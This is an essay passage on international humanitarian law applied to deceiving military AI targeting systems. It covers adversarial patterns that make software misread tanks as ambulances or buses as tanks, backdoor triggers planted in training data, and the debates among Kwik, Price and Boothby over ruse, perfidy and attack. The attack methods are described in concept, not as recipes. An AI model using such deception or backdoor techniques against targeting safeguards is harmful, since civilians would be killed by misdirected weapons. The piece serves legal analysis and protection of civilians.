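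Reviewers also have to be willing to disagree with the software. One source reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender recommended, which gives reason to doubt that they are. The haste may reflect pressure to approve targets quickly as much as trust in the machine, but either way a check that short would be a weak defence. An army could measure how careful its reviewers are by mixing images with known errors into their work and counting how many errors they catch.

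## The law of war on deceiving a targeting algorithm

Careful human review matters legally as well as tactically, because an army still has duties towards civilians when an enemy deceives its software. The enemy has duties too, but lawyers have written much less about those. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines them in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024). He asks what the law requires of a fighter who puts on patterned sunglasses to fool an AI.

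No treaty deals specifically with adversarial examples. Most of the relevant general rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- An attack is an act of violence against the adversary. A painted pattern is not violent in itself, but since the rise of cyber warfare many lawyers also count acts that have violent effects.
- A ruse misleads an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. The Protocol permits ruses and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.
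- Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing people this way, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire.
- Both sides must take constant care to spare civilians. An attacker must also check that its targets are military, take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, and hold back if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

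The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but lawyers generally think its ban on perfidy reflects customary law, which binds all states. The United States does not accept that the customary ban covers using perfidy to capture an enemy.

### A pattern that hides a tank

A patch on a tank's roof that hides the tank from a drone's detector is very probably a lawful ruse. Kwik compares it to camouflage and cites a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare that lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as ruses. The same reasoning would cover tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks.

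Some lawyers define hostilities broadly enough to include anything that reduces an enemy's military capacity. On that view, a pattern that blinded a whole fleet of drones might count as an attack. Kwik thinks this would make little practical difference, since hiding a tank adds little risk for civilians and an attacker's duties would be easy to meet.

That holds only if the pattern is used only to hide something. RAND's patches were also designed to cause false detections. If such a patch worked against an armed drone, the drone might fire at something else, which would raise the same problem as the bus discussed below.

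### A tank that a machine reads as an ambulance

Suppose the pattern instead makes the software label the tank an ambulance, though a person would still see a tank. An autonomous weapon holds its fire, and the crew uses the pause to kill enemy soldiers. This would plainly be perfidy if the crew had painted a visible red cross on the tank. Lawyers disagree about whether it is perfidy when only a machine mistakes the tank for an ambulance.

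The disagreement began with computers in general. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, discusses malware that poses as a manufacturer's update and makes an enemy official's pacemaker malfunction. Most of the manual's experts thought this was perfidy, but the rest disagreed because they thought perfidy must betray the confidence of a human being.

Price (2020), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, sides with the minority. The Protocol refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something, and he argues that computers have no beliefs. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime requires the accused to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and the US law on military commissions uses the same phrase. Price also thinks the ban exists to preserve trust between people, so that a soldier can believe an offer of surrender.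 An army may lawfully use an enemy's passwords because each side is responsible for guarding its own, and he thinks the same rule should apply to computer systems.

He admits that this can look arbitrary. The attack is perfidy if the pacemaker's owner has to approve the false update on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically. He answers that the wrong lies in the deception, since the law already allows killing a lawful target.

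Kwik also preferred the human reading in 2024, arguing that machines only execute their programming. Velenczei concluded in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that deceiving an autonomous system could rarely, if ever, count as perfidy under current law.

By June 2026 both had come to the opposite view. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), they and Samuel White imagine a convoy of robot vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. The three argue that the software relied on the signal in the sense that matters for perfidy, because the signal caused it to withhold fire. They would apply the same test to a signal that looks like random noise to a person but that software classifies as a medical convoy.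 They limit their argument to deliberate deception by the people who design or direct the system.

Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's weapons spare ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. If the law allowed this, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and people in real ambulances would die.

Price foresaw this problem and gave the example of a sticker on a soldier's clothing that a weapon classifies as a red cross. He suggests that states extend a different rule, the ban on misusing the red cross emblem, to cover images meant to look like the emblem to a machine. That ban applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and using it would avoid the question of whether a machine can trust. The present rule probably does not go that far. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether it covers an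 email that falsely appears to come from a Red Cross address, and a pattern that no person would recognise is even less like the emblem.

The compliance paradox is a good reason for states to outlaw the trick, but Price's reading better describes what a court could punish today. To convict, a judge would have to explain how someone who deceived only a machine had deceived "one or more persons". White, Kwik and Velenczei do not address that wording.

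The dispute matters less when a person acts on the algorithm's output. If the label "ambulance" appears on a screen and an officer cancels the strike, the pattern has deceived the officer. Even in 2024, Kwik thought perfidy would be easier to argue in such a case. According to the Tallinn experts, the person deceived does not have to be the person who dies.

It may also be hard to show that the tank's crew meant to abuse the law. A crew that improvises a disguise may notice only that drones have stopped attacking, without knowing whether the software classifies the tank as an ambulance, a tractor or nothing. Kwik thinks intent is easier to establish if the opponent chose the protected label. Someone who computed the pattern on a captured copy of the model could see which label the model assigned, and could hardly claim not to have known.

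If the tank drives past without harming anyone, its crew has not broken the ban on perfidy. Kwik still considers the trick undesirable because it undermines legal protection.

Kwik also considers a pattern that makes software report dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that the enemy calls off a strike. Using real civilians this way is human shielding, which is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary civilians isn't human shielding, since nobody is in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree. An army deceived this way might later disbelieve its software when the civilians were real.

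### A weapon sent towards a civilian bus

In the third example, a pattern makes an enemy's weapon misidentify a civilian bus as a tank. The enemy launched the weapon, but the side that made the pattern caused it to target the bus. In Kwik's view, whether that side has carried out an attack depends on what it wanted and could foresee.

| What the author of the pattern wants the weapon to do | Is using the pattern an attack? |
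|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes |
| Waste its shots on anything else | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook real targets | Normally no |

Someone who deliberately tricks a weapon into hitting a civilian bus is attacking civilians and may be committing a war crime, even if the weapon belongs to the enemy. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an army that has patterned turtle figurines handed out at a market in an occupied town. The occupier's automatic guns mistake the figurines for rifles and shoot the people carrying them. Kwik considers handing out the figurines to be the attack.

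Lawyers disagree more about someone who deceives the algorithm only to save the tank and does not care where the weapon goes. In the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes Britain aimed to draw the bombs away from military targets.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by another group of experts, says that someone who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee indiscriminate strikes, those duties seem to stay with the side that launched the weapon. Kwik argues that foreseeing such strikes should be enough for the person interfering to take on those duties. The side that owns the weapon often cannot detect the pattern before it takes effect, so whoever made the pattern may be the only one able to protect the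 people on the bus.

Whether placing a false target counts as an attack affects where a unit may put it. Suppose the unit can use either a disused quarry or a site near a bus station. Even if placing the target is not an attack, the unit must take constant care to spare civilians, so it may not use the site near the bus station if a massacre is the obvious result. If it is an attack, the unit must also weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and choose the quarry if that is feasible.

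William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, took a narrower view in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (August 2026). He sees a strong argument that someone who takes complete control of a weapon and causes harm with it becomes the attacker. He finds it hard to call merely deflecting a weapon an attack, because the violence still comes from the side that fired. He expects many cases in between to be difficult. A pattern that makes a bus look like a tank is probably one of them, since it gives the weapon a new target without giving anyone control of it.

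Kwik's test protects civilians better, but it puts a heavier burden on defenders. A crew that diverts a missile from a power station would count as an attacker if it could foresee the missile landing among houses, and it might have only seconds to weigh the harm. Where the crew can't foresee the result, Kwik's answer is much the same as Boothby's.

Intent and foresight are also hard to prove, especially if whoever made the pattern removes it afterwards. Kwik suggests inferring them from the technique used. If someone secretly trains a model to make a chosen error whenever a certain trigger appears, that person controls the timing and the outcome, and almost certainly intended the result. But someone who corrupts training data a month before the enemy uses the weapon may have no idea where the weapon will fire.

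### Duties of the side that uses the AI

An army's duties to civilians do not depend on the enemy's conduct, so an enemy's illegal trick does not excuse the army's own carelessness. Kwik argues that even when the trick counts as the enemy's attack, the army that owns the weapon must keep monitoring it and intervene if it becomes a danger to civilians.

The Protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Boothby thinks armies must do everything feasible to keep a weapon robust against known kinds of interference that would make it indiscriminate. Kwik limits the army's responsibility to deceptions it could foresee and identify. An army that trained its model on data of unknown origin would be easier to blame than an army that took every reasonable step and still missed a well-hidden trigger. Commanders may rely on the official review, but they must respond to signs in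 the field that an enemy is deceiving the weapon.

Now that the turtle experiment, RAND's study and two DARPA programmes are public, an army could hardly claim that patterned vehicles were unforeseeable, though it might still be unable to spot a particular pattern. A legal review based only on tests against undisguised vehicles would therefore be hard to defend. The army should also keep good records, because Kwik expects that only the weapon's owner will be able to work out afterwards what deceived it.

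### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that existing international law, including the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva was discussing more detailed rules. The group's draft from that month, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention deception by an enemy, but several of its provisions are relevant to it.

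The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also says states should confine such weapons to a defined area and to military objects. The limit on area would help most against patterns that trick a weapon into attacking a bus, provided no buses run in that area.

Another provision calls for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. This could slow retraining. If models in Ukraine need to change every week, as Allen's colleague believes, an army would have to review them weekly or argue that the changes are not significant. Under the draft, a weapon should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by learning during use, which might rule out some defences that adapt while an enemy probes them.

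The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The final wording may therefore differ from the December draft. Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

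The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons from targeting people directly and restricts them to objects that are military by nature. Such a treaty would outlaw the guns in Kwik's turtle story, but it would give the bus less protection, because a weapon that lawfully targets tanks could still mistake a bus for one.

The review conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) also mentions opposition from the United States and reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

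An expert manual may come sooner. Völkerrechtsblog's page on Jonathan Kwik lists him among the drafters of a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027. Like the Tallinn and Oslo manuals, it would not bind any state.
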